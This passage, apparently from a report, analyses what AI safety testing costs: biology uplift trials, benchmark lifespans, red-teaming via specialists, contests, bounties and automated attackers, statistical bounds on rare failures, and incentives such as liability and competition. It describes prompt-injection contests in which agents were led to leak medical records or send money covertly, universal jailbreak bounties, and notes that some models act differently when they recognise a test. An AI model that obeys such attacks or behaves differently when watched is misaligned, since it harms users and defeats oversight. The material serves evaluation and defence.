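The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger trial would have produced a clearer result but cost more.

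METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Four people also worked on it full-time for more than a year. In METR's essay, a member of the trial's team argues that a shortage of skilled staff holds back such trials more than a shortage of money. They add that most of the costs are fixed, so the organisers can easily give participants another model. That is true if the trial is testing whether AI in general helps. To measure each model's effect separately, the organisers would need a group of participants for each one, and even 77 people were too few.

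A cheaper study from the same month, done entirely on computers, reached a very different conclusion. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI help did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. Both results can be right, because answering biology questions and handling living cells are different skills. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

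By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had replaced the models used in the trial. Four new frontier models came out while it was still running. This delay weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If the trial had shown that models from mid-2025 helped novices a great deal, their more capable successors would very likely have done so too. A finding of little help can't be extended to later models in the same way, and Hong and colleagues caution against using theirs as an estimate of the worst case.

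The trial still has some lasting value. It showed how rarely novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and later studies can use that figure for comparison. It also showed that high scores on written tests can overstate how much a model helps in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

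METR proposes running trials like this about twice a year and using the results to interpret the quicker tests that developers run on every model. At $1.9 million each, two a year would cost $3.8 million, though a practised team might work faster. The plan depends on developers being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards if the model runs on its own servers, but can't recall the model if anyone can download its parameters.

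### How long a test stays useful

A test suite loses value as models improve, until it reaches saturation and no longer tells the leading models apart. It is like a machine that wears out, so each model's share of the build cost depends on how long the suite lasts as well as on how many models the evaluator tests:

charge per model = build cost ÷ (useful life in years × models tested a year)

If the tests cost $3 million to build, stay useful for 14 months and are run on ten models a year, the build cost works out to about $257,000 per model. The table varies the useful life and the number of models a year while keeping the build cost at $3 million.

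| Useful life | 2 models a year | 10 models a year | 20 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $3,000,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| 14 months | $1,286,000 | $257,000 | $129,000 |
| 3 years | $500,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

In the previous section's example, running the tests on one model version cost an assumed $100,000. Building a suite can easily cost more per model than running it, unless the suite lasts for years or the evaluator tests many models with it.

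The hardest part of FrontierMath lasted fourteen months. OpenAI had paid for the original set, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI also commissioned an expansion with harder problems. Epoch AI launched this expansion, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 unpublished problems, or 13%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

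Late in that period, in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, so 38% of the set had been faulty for about eleven months. The corrected version lasted only about three months. The same checking would have been much more useful before launch.

Leaked answers can also shorten a test suite's useful life. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and five of them were among those 20, so OpenAI's access doesn't explain the model's success. Withholding problems costs little, but it leaves the evaluator with fewer problems from which to draw firm conclusions.

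For safety purposes, a test can become obsolete well before models saturate it. Once a model matches experts on written tests, developers can no longer argue, as they used to, that it poses little biological risk because it does worse than experts, even if its score is still far from perfect. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, and that models now beat most new tests within months. If we assume that a $2.9 million suite can rule out danger for only six months, ruling out danger this way costs $5.8 million a year. On that basis, a $1.9 million laboratory trial looks less extravagant. An old suite can still show when a smaller or cheaper model reaches the level that the leading models passed earlier.

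Epoch AI has tried to make its next test last longer by using problems that no one has solved. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes how a program first checks a model's solution and a mathematician then confirms it. No answer can leak because none exists yet, and the test remains useful as long as some problems are unsolved. But this works only where a program can recognise a correct answer that nobody has seen, which is much harder to arrange for laboratory work than for mathematics. A model that solves none of the problems also scores zero even if it came close, so evaluators still need easier tests to see an ability developing.

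## What red-teaming costs

Unlike a test suite, red-teaming looks for failures that nobody has listed yet, so developers can't know beforehand how many weaknesses they will find for their money. They pay for specialists, contests with prizes, bounties for weaknesses that outsiders report, or software that attacks the model automatically.

### Hired specialists

A developer that hires specialists pays for their time whether or not they break the model. Gray Swan's page *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises testers picked from the top performers in the company's public contests. The client receives reproducible transcripts, judgments of each failure's severity, and data on every attempt, but the page doesn't list prices.

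Hourly rates for red-teamers are hard to find. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), a study of AI attacks on a practice computer network, uses an illustrative rate of $150 an hour for a junior security tester. If five people each worked 80 hours at that rate, they would cost $60,000. Someone who can also judge whether an answer about a virus is accurate enough to be dangerous probably charges more.

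Specialists can work on an unreleased model under contract and concentrate on the danger that worries the developer most. But a small team can't try everything. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that people test inconsistently and overlook some lines of attack. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss inputs that look unnatural but work very well as attacks. Automated methods with access to a model's internals can find these inputs.

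### Open contests

In an open contest, the organiser sets a prize pool and lets many people attack the models. Gray Swan has published results from two contests on leading models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the larger one, which ran for a month in spring 2025 with sponsors including UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 44 simulated settings, participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by disclosing a patient's medical records.

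*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with a stricter definition of success. In most of its scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and gave its user no sign of it.

| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
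| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per attempt | about 10 cents | about 15 cents |
| Prize money per success | about $2.77 | $4.63 |

The prizes are only part of the cost. Assuming each attempt in the larger contest used five cents of computing, computing would have added $90,000. Someone also had to write the scenarios and judge the results. In the larger contest, AI systems made the first judgment, and experts from the British and American government institutes were available to hear appeals.

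The contestants bear most of the risk of finding nothing. Both prize pools average about $86 per participant, which is less than $9 an hour if each participant spent ten hours. An organiser may not have to pay at all. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest in which people tried to make an AI payment agent send money against its rules. The organiser set aside $5,000 of the $6,500 pool for the hardest level, but nobody won it, so the organiser received 853 attacks on that level without paying a prize.

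A contest's main advantage is the variety of people it attracts. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. Four of the five each came from a single participant. A developer who hired five of the 464 participants at random would have had about a 96% chance of missing all four of those people. Gray Swan doesn't choose at random, but past winners may not be the people who find the next new template.

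Contestants can only find weaknesses in the situations the organiser sets up. Dziemian and colleagues' contest gave an attacker a single turn, so it couldn't reveal failures that develop over a long conversation. Prizes for the number of successes also encourage people to repeat what already works. The larger contest included some models before their release, but few developers would want to give thousands of strangers an unreleased model with its biological safeguards turned off.

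### Bounties for reported weaknesses

A bounty pays only for a result that meets the developer's terms, so the person searching bears almost all the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of dangerous questions.

OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount in April for a jailbreak that worked on five biological questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and turned the temporary programme into a permanent private one. GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 in the programme at the end of that month, and OpenAI tells participants directly about later changes.

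Anthropic's maximum reward has risen too, from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025, both times for attacks on safeguards the company hadn't yet released. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that produces detailed answers to the programme's biological questions. The programme runs continuously and gives participants free access to a copy of the company's latest model and safeguards.

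Better safeguards may be one reason for the higher rewards. A specialist who values their time at $150 an hour and sees a 10% chance of winning $50,000 can justify about 33 hours of work. If better safeguards reduce that chance to 2%, the same bounty justifies fewer than seven hours, so the developer has to offer more to get the same amount of work.

Both companies select participants from applicants and require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has discretion over what earns a reward, and participants need its consent to publish a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it.

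OpenAI also has a Safety Bug Bounty open to the public. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that the program covers cases such as an outsider taking control of a user's AI agent, but excludes jailbreaks. For such a case to qualify, the agent must misbehave in at least half of attempts.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises these terms as too narrow. It argues that a failure can do great harm even if it happens only once, so the 50% requirement is far too strict. It also objects that only people with relevant experience can join the private programmes, and that OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it accepts or rejects. When the essay appeared, OpenAI's public programme had paid rewards for six weaknesses, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250,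 the minimum.

According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but too few people may have been looking, or OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. The programme was also new. The essay dates it from July 2025, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* says OpenAI announced it on 26 March 2026.

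OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to the essay, but it had already explained the limits. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the company wants to reward bugs it can fix, not requests for general improvements, and it uses private programmes for some kinds of jailbreak. This is reasonable for a repair programme, but it excludes failures with no simple fix, which may be the most important ones to know about. The July changes addressed one complaint, that the biological programme lasted only about three months, but kept the confidentiality agreement.

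Some secrecy is justified because a published biological jailbreak could help an attacker. But when several models share a weakness, secrecy can keep other developers from learning about it. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, and those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Someone who finds such a weakness while working under Anthropic's terms can't warn other developers without the company's consent, though the terms allow Anthropic to share the information itself. The contest's organisers gave each developer the data on its own models and gave all the data to UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing unit.

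The survey in *FLARE-AI* found that many AI researchers didn't know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. *FLARE-AI* also examined 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports.

OpenAI pays more for the best conventional security findings than for a universal biological jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional flaw in OpenAI's software can earn a base reward of $100,000, and up to $172,000 with bonuses. An ordinary critical flaw earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, which is less than the reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

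A jailbreak can cost a developer far more than any of these rewards. One that worked on Anthropic's Fable 5 prompted US export controls, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

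### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is usually a language model or a script that writes attacks, sends them to the target and tries again with variations. The developer pays for software and computing even if the attacker finds nothing, but each failed attempt costs very little. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a trial in which such a system attacked Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. It made 7,727 attempts in about three hours, succeeded in about 85% of its attacks and labelled 232 findings as critical. These figures come from the system's own developers, and a high success rate against one model is weak evidence of how the system would do against a better-protected one.

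Judging the results can cost more than running the attacks. At an assumed five cents each, the 7,727 attempts would cost about $390. If an expert at $150 an hour spent ten minutes checking each of the 232 critical findings, that would take about 39 hours and cost $5,800. The system pursued only 68 goals, so many of the findings probably overlap, and someone would also have to sort out which ones do.

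A program can check some results automatically, such as those from hacking exercises. Answers about biology are harder to check because they can sound dangerous but be wrong. False findings also waste money. In the network study, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $8.26 per confirmed finding without supporting software, partly because it reported flaws that didn't exist. With the software, the cost fell to $3.63.

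The same study estimated that a junior tester would need 8 to 16 hours to cover the practice network, at a cost of $1,200 to $2,400, while the AI system cost $112. The network was deliberately full of flaws, which made the automated search look better than it would on a real network. The study tested an AI attacking computers, not an attack on an AI, so it gives only a rough idea of what automation might save in red-teaming AI systems.

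In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared manual and automated attacks on language models. They used records from Crucible, a practice site run by their company, Dreadnode, where 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand. In some challenges that called for creativity, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

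The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of automation. People chose their own method, and those who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or more determined. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who used automation. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly counted against the manual method. More than half of the automated cases also included manual work.

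*AIRTBench* (2025) tested AI agents on challenges that people had also attempted. Three models solved a challenge that only 6% of people had solved, taking between 0.3 and 18.4 minutes. None of the 11 models solved another challenge that 99 of 444 people had solved. The human times on these challenges reach 195 hours, which almost certainly includes breaks, so they can't show how much paid work the agents would save.

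An automated attacker tends to miss failures that its designers didn't tell it to look for, and people still have to choose its goals and decide what counts as success. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker on strategies from its contests, so the attacker can try people's ideas on many more models and variations. But the company still depends on people for many of its new strategies.

### What one weakness costs

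A buyer can compare these methods by their cost per distinct weakness found, but the result depends heavily on what counts as distinct. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their contest into 27 strategies and also identified the five widely effective templates. One template accounted for 63 successful attacks in their sample, across nine models and 21 scenarios. Counting those as 63 separate weaknesses would make the contest look much more productive than it was.

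| What counts as one weakness | Number | Prize money per weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful attack | 8,648 | $4.63 |
| A strategy | 27 | $1,481 |
| A widely effective template | 5 | $8,000 |

None of these counts measures how much harm a weakness could do. Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, so a cheap search may just have found many minor weaknesses.

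A successful attack costs more as safeguards improve because more attempts fail. Its average cost is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. In the same contest, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. If the prize pool is spread evenly over all attempts, a success cost about $1.73 against Gemini and about $29 against Claude, 17 times as much.

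The gap is much smaller if each scenario counts only once. Attackers broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main contest, at about $78 per scenario, and Claude in 13, at about $136. Many of the cheap successes against Gemini must have repeated failures that someone had already found. The more expensive successes against Claude were also more informative, because they usually worked on weaker models too, while none of the sampled attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude.

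A high cost per weakness can also result from a poor search. Suppose a developer spends $60,000 on specialists who find two weaknesses, at $30,000 each. The model may have few weaknesses left, or the specialists may have lacked the right skills, run out of time or looked in the wrong places. The $5,000 prize in *APort Vault* may also have gone unclaimed because the search was limited. The contest stayed open from March to August, but almost 98% of all attacks came in the first week.

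Dziemian and colleagues could rule out some of these explanations because people attacked all the models in the same contest. They hid the models' names and selected a model at random by default, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers. The difference between Gemini and Claude is therefore probably due mainly to the models. A developer that tests only its own model can't make this comparison, but it could ask the same specialists to attack an older version with ten known weaknesses. If they found only two of the ten, finding none in the new model would not be very reassuring.

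## Testing costs compared with the scale of deployment

A developer pays to test a model version before release, and its customers may then use it billions of times. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users. Assuming each sends 20 requests a week, they would send 100 billion in just over four weeks.

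### Cost per use

The table spreads an assumed $1 million of testing over the uses of three models. It also assumes that the two developers who charge for their models earn one cent per use.

| | Uses | Revenue | Testing cost per use | Testing as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 100 billion | $1 billion | $0.01 per thousand | 0.1% |
| Small developer | 10 million | $100,000 | $0.10 each | 1,000% |
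| Maker of an openly released model | unknown, perhaps 100 billion | none per use | perhaps $0.01 per thousand | no revenue to compare |

Spending $1 million on testing would be negligible for the large developer but would be ten times the small developer's revenue. The small developer's model would need 10 billion uses for that amount to equal 1% of revenue. Even a budget of $10,000, which paid for 1,000 agent runs in the earlier example, would take 10% of the small developer's revenue.

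The harm from bad medical advice grows roughly with the number of people who ask, so a model with few users could reasonably have a small budget for testing that risk. Having few users doesn't justify a small budget for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, because one capable user is enough to cause the harm.

A small company can avoid much of the testing cost by building its product on a large developer's already tested model, but the test results may not apply to the new product. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding shouldn't automatically carry over to a different setting, such as a product that connects the model to patient records.

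High fixed testing costs can also keep a model off the market. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model how a developer decides to test and release an AI system. They leave fixed testing costs out of their main analysis, but note that with such costs some systems would be neither tested nor released, and that a developer would choose a different cutoff for these systems than a planner acting for society would.

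The maker of an openly released model lets anyone download the parameters, so it earns nothing when people use the model and usually can't count the uses. Testing may cost as little per use as it does for the large developer, but the maker has to recover the whole $1 million in some other way, perhaps by selling hosting or support. Testing before release also matters more here, because the maker can't recall the model.

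### Rare failures and the number of tests

The testing cost per use falls in proportion to volume only if the amount of testing stays the same. A model with more users has more chances to fail, so a developer that wants to limit the total number of failures has to run more tests.

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator can find the highest plausible failure rate by setting this chance to 5%:

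(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The same rule gives the 300 runs needed to catch sabotage at a 1% rate in the earlier example. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million takes 3 million tests.

Three million tests would cost $30,000 at one cent each, a plausible price for a short question with automatic grading. They would cost $30 million at $10 per agent run, and $504 million at the Zero Energy median of $168. An evaluator with $1 million could afford 100,000 runs at $10 each, which would lower the bound to three in 100,000.

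One in a million sounds very safe, but at that rate 100 billion uses would still bring 100,000 failures. The expected number of failures in N uses is N × p, and the test result limits this to about 3N/n. To expect at most k failures, the evaluator therefore needs:

n ≥ 3N/k

| Uses (N) | Failures accepted (k) | Tests needed (n) | Cost at one cent each | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $3 million |
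| 100 billion | 100,000 | 3 million | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 100 billion | 100 | 3 billion | $30 million | $30 billion |
| 100 billion | 1 | 300 billion | $3 billion | $3 trillion |

The true number of failures may be much lower than k, or even zero, but fewer tests couldn't establish that.

If each test costs c, this testing costs 3c/k per use, however many uses there are. With one-cent tests and a limit of 100 failures, the small and large developers both pay three cents per hundred uses. The large developer loses its cost advantage when both must meet the same limit on total failures.

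Whether a developer should limit the failure rate or the total number of failures depends on the harm. For ordinary mistakes, a constant rate is a reasonable goal because the model's benefits also grow with use. If a single failure could kill many people, the total matters more. The last row of the table shows that random testing can't provide enough assurance in that case, because the evaluator would have to run three tests for every later use.

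Evaluators can run far fewer tests if they test only the kinds of request that could lead to the failure. If one use in 1,000 concerns biology, 100 billion uses include 100 million such requests, and checking that no more than 100 of them would fail takes 3 million tests instead of 3 billion. But evaluators have to know beforehand which requests could lead to the failure. Strictly, they also have to restart the count of tests whenever the developer fixes a failure, because the earlier results came from a different version.

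In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from each test request. One harmless answer doesn't show whether a request would produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts or once in a billion, so they estimated that probability for each request, mostly from the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. They then fitted a line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test set and extended it to predict how risky the worst request in a much larger set would be.

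"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested a method for predicting risk at deployment scale from a much smaller set of requests. The tests used requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and Anthropic models that are now old. When the method used 900 requests to make predictions about 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In tests of predicting the riskiest request, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast is still useful for a failure that the evaluator hasn't yet seen.

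The experiments produced forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as were tested. At that ratio, a forecast for 100 billion requests would need 100 million test requests, which would cost $1 million at one cent each. But the misuse forecasts covered at most 90,000 requests, so it isn't clear that the same trend would hold for 100 billion.

Both the 3/n rule and these forecasts assume that the test requests are a random sample of the requests people will make later. Attackers instead search for a request that works, then repeat it or share it. A jailbreak that would turn up by chance once in 100 billion requests could turn up thousands of times a day after someone posts it on a forum. Three million random tests would almost certainly miss it, so developers also need red-teaming.

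After release, a new tool or a different group of customers can also produce requests unlike those in the test. Because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, even an exact copy of the customers' requests may give a misleading failure rate. The tests may not be independent either. Three million tests made by rewording 1,000 prompts may provide little more evidence than 1,000 tests, which can bound the failure rate no tighter than 0.3%.

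A developer can avoid some of these problems by first releasing the model to a limited group of users. Guerreiro and colleagues represent the chance that such a trial reveals the risks as (users ÷ κ)^α. Here κ is the number of users at which the risks are certain to be revealed, and α, which is less than 1, determines how much a small trial can reveal. With assumed values of 100 million for κ and 0.5 for α, a trial with 1 million users has a 10% chance of revealing the risks, and one with 25 million has a 50% chance. Larger trials also expose more people to harm.

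Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 has been cited as an example of a trial release. Trial releases are most useful when the risks are very uncertain and the developer can withdraw the model afterwards.

### The price of delay

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Gupta, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*). Annualised revenue is the current pace of sales extended over 12 months (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026), so OpenAI was taking in about $137 million a day. If a delay stopped all of that revenue, OpenAI would lose about $959 million a week.

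That is far too high, because OpenAI goes on selling its existing models while it tests a new one. Only the extra revenue from the new model is at stake:

cost of delay = days of delay × (daily revenue with the new model − daily revenue without it)

The extra revenue from a release can be close to zero. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2, its annualised revenue was about the same as two months earlier. Forlini (2026) reported the same slowdown in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Two weeks is a short time to judge a new product, though, and Gupta notes that a billing error had given most users an unintended discount on the new models. Revenue might have fallen without the release.

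The figure for the third quarter is much higher. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion. Revenue grew by about $3.3 billion, or $36 million a day. New models can account for only part of the increase, because OpenAI had also cut its prices and put more effort into selling agents.

The next table starts from $137 million a day and varies the share that the new model adds. The highest share, 25%, is close to the full third-quarter increase.

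| Extra revenue from the new model (assumed) | One day's delay | One week | Three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.4 million | $9.6 million | $29 million |
| 5% | $6.8 million | $48 million | $144 million |
| 25% | $34 million | $240 million | $719 million |

OpenAI takes in about $1 million every ten minutes, so even if a new model adds only 1% to revenue, one day of delay costs more than the assumed $1 million test bill. Cottier's guess that thorough evaluation would cost millions of dollars a year is equivalent to perhaps an hour or two of OpenAI's revenue. A large developer that tests too little is therefore more likely to worry about the time than the direct cost.

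The table probably overstates the loss. Extra sales require extra computing power, and OpenAI is far from making a profit. PYMNTS puts its third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Some of the sales may also just come later. If a model goes on sale a week late but stays on sale a week longer, the developer loses little more than a week's interest on the money. It loses the full amount if the next model replaces this one on a fixed date.

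Testing delays a release only if it adds time to the schedule, so developers have a strong reason to fit it into time they need anyway, even if that means testing for less time.

### Why a developer may test too little

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and testing and repairs would halve that chance. The testing and repairs would save society $50 million on average, so they would be worth doing if they cost $20 million, including the cost of delaying release. But a developer that had to pay for only a fifth of the harm would save only $10 million on average, so it would do better financially by not testing. Economists call the harm that falls on others an external cost.

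Liability can correct this by making those who cause harm pay for it afterwards, and safety regulation can do so by setting requirements beforehand. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to administer.

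Developers usually know more about their own models than governments do. This favours liability, which lets developers decide how much care to take. Kalkar and colleagues draw a different conclusion from Shavell's analysis. They argue that a company can know more than anyone else about a risk and still spend too little on understanding it, so it should have to pay for independent checks.

Liability gives too weak an incentive when a developer can't pay for the harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls people and firms "judgment proof" if they can't fully pay what a court orders. In a later model, Shavell (2005) found that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause take too little care and engage in the risky activity too often. The model is about individuals, but he expected many of the conclusions to hold for firms.

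The largest AI developers can pay for a great deal of harm, but a catastrophe could exceed their assets. OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Gupta. Suppose its model had a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm would be $1 billion, but OpenAI's expected liability would be only about $130 million, because it can't pay more than it has. The gap is proportionally wider for a small company. Suppose one has $20 million in assets and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm would be $1 million but the expected liability only $20,000, so fear of lawsuits would justify spending at most $20,000 on tests.

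Victims may also have no one to sue. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent message may never find out which model wrote it, and the maker of a downloaded model has no record of what people do with it. Liability does cost less to administer, because courts need to act only after someone has suffered harm, while a regulator has to check models that would never have caused any.

Shavell concluded that society was broadly right to control typical accidents through liability and to directly regulate serious dangers to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, courts could deal with an AI agent that deletes a customer's files, but the risk of AI helping someone make a biological weapon calls for rules set beforehand.

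A developer that had to pay for all the harm could still test too little if it underestimated the risk. In the first example, if it put the chance of harm at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would expect testing to save $5 million instead of $50 million. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that a regulator can't observe what they believe. Under those assumptions, a tax based on expected or actual harm generally fails to produce the right amount of testing. They propose that the regulator decide whether a system needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether the developer may release it to everyone.

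Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles were earlier more favourable to liability. Their 2023 paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome for society, even when developers couldn't pay for all the harm. That result depends on testing being cheap, which is doubtful if the cost includes delay. The 2026 version models only one developer, so it can't show how competition affects testing.

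When a developer publishes a test method or a weakness that other models share, its competitors can use the information for free. Such knowledge is a public good, because one company's use of it leaves just as much for the others and it is hard to charge them for it. Suppose a $3 million study would save five developers $1 million each. Together they would save $5 million, but none of them would pay for the study alone. A developer that does pay may lose customers if it publishes bad results, but if it keeps the results secret, the others have to repeat the work or go without.

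Waiting costs more when competitors don't wait. Suppose two developers could each spend two extra weeks on tests and repairs. Each would save $30 million in expected liability and lose $20 million in postponed sales, a net gain of $10 million. But if only one waits, it also loses $150 million of business to the other. Each therefore does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and give up the $10 million. An enforceable rule requiring both to wait would make both better off, even before counting the benefit to the public.

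Anthropic's recent results suggest that falling behind can be expensive. The Straits Times reports that its revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, after growing by more than 140% in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. It also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Neither explanation involves safety testing, but a long delay for tests could also leave a developer's models weaker relative to its rivals'.

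In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy that could have prevented a release. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that such commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", because the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest continue. thezvi finds a similar position in the share filing, which he takes to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This argument is convenient for a company that would lose business by waiting, but it may still be sincere, since the developers in the example face that choice.

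### Reputation, lawsuits and customers

Developers test their models even where no law requires it, partly because a failure after release can be expensive for them too. In its share filing, Anthropic warned that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also warned that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

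If withdrawing a model would cost an assumed $500 million and testing makes withdrawal two percentage points less likely, testing saves the developer $10 million on average. At OpenAI's current revenue, that saving would cover $1 million of tests plus the revenue lost to a six-day delay if the model adds 1% to revenue, but only a one-day delay if it adds 5%. The more revenue a developer expects from a model, the less reason it has to delay release for testing.

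Anthropic has acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The warnings in its IPO filing are weak evidence of how much such risks influence its decisions. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who notes that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks before selling shares.

Reputation encourages testing only if outsiders can trace a failure to the developer and distinguish careful companies from careless ones. An accident at one company may also reduce trust in all of them, including the careful ones.

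Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, so insurance may not cover such claims. A rich developer without insurance has a stronger reason to test because it would have to pay damages itself. For a small developer, the lack of insurance may mainly mean that victims receive less.

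A company's legal form can give its managers more freedom to pay for safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Its managers could therefore justify some tests that don't pay for themselves. But thezvi thinks the company is willing to spend more on safety than the filing suggests.

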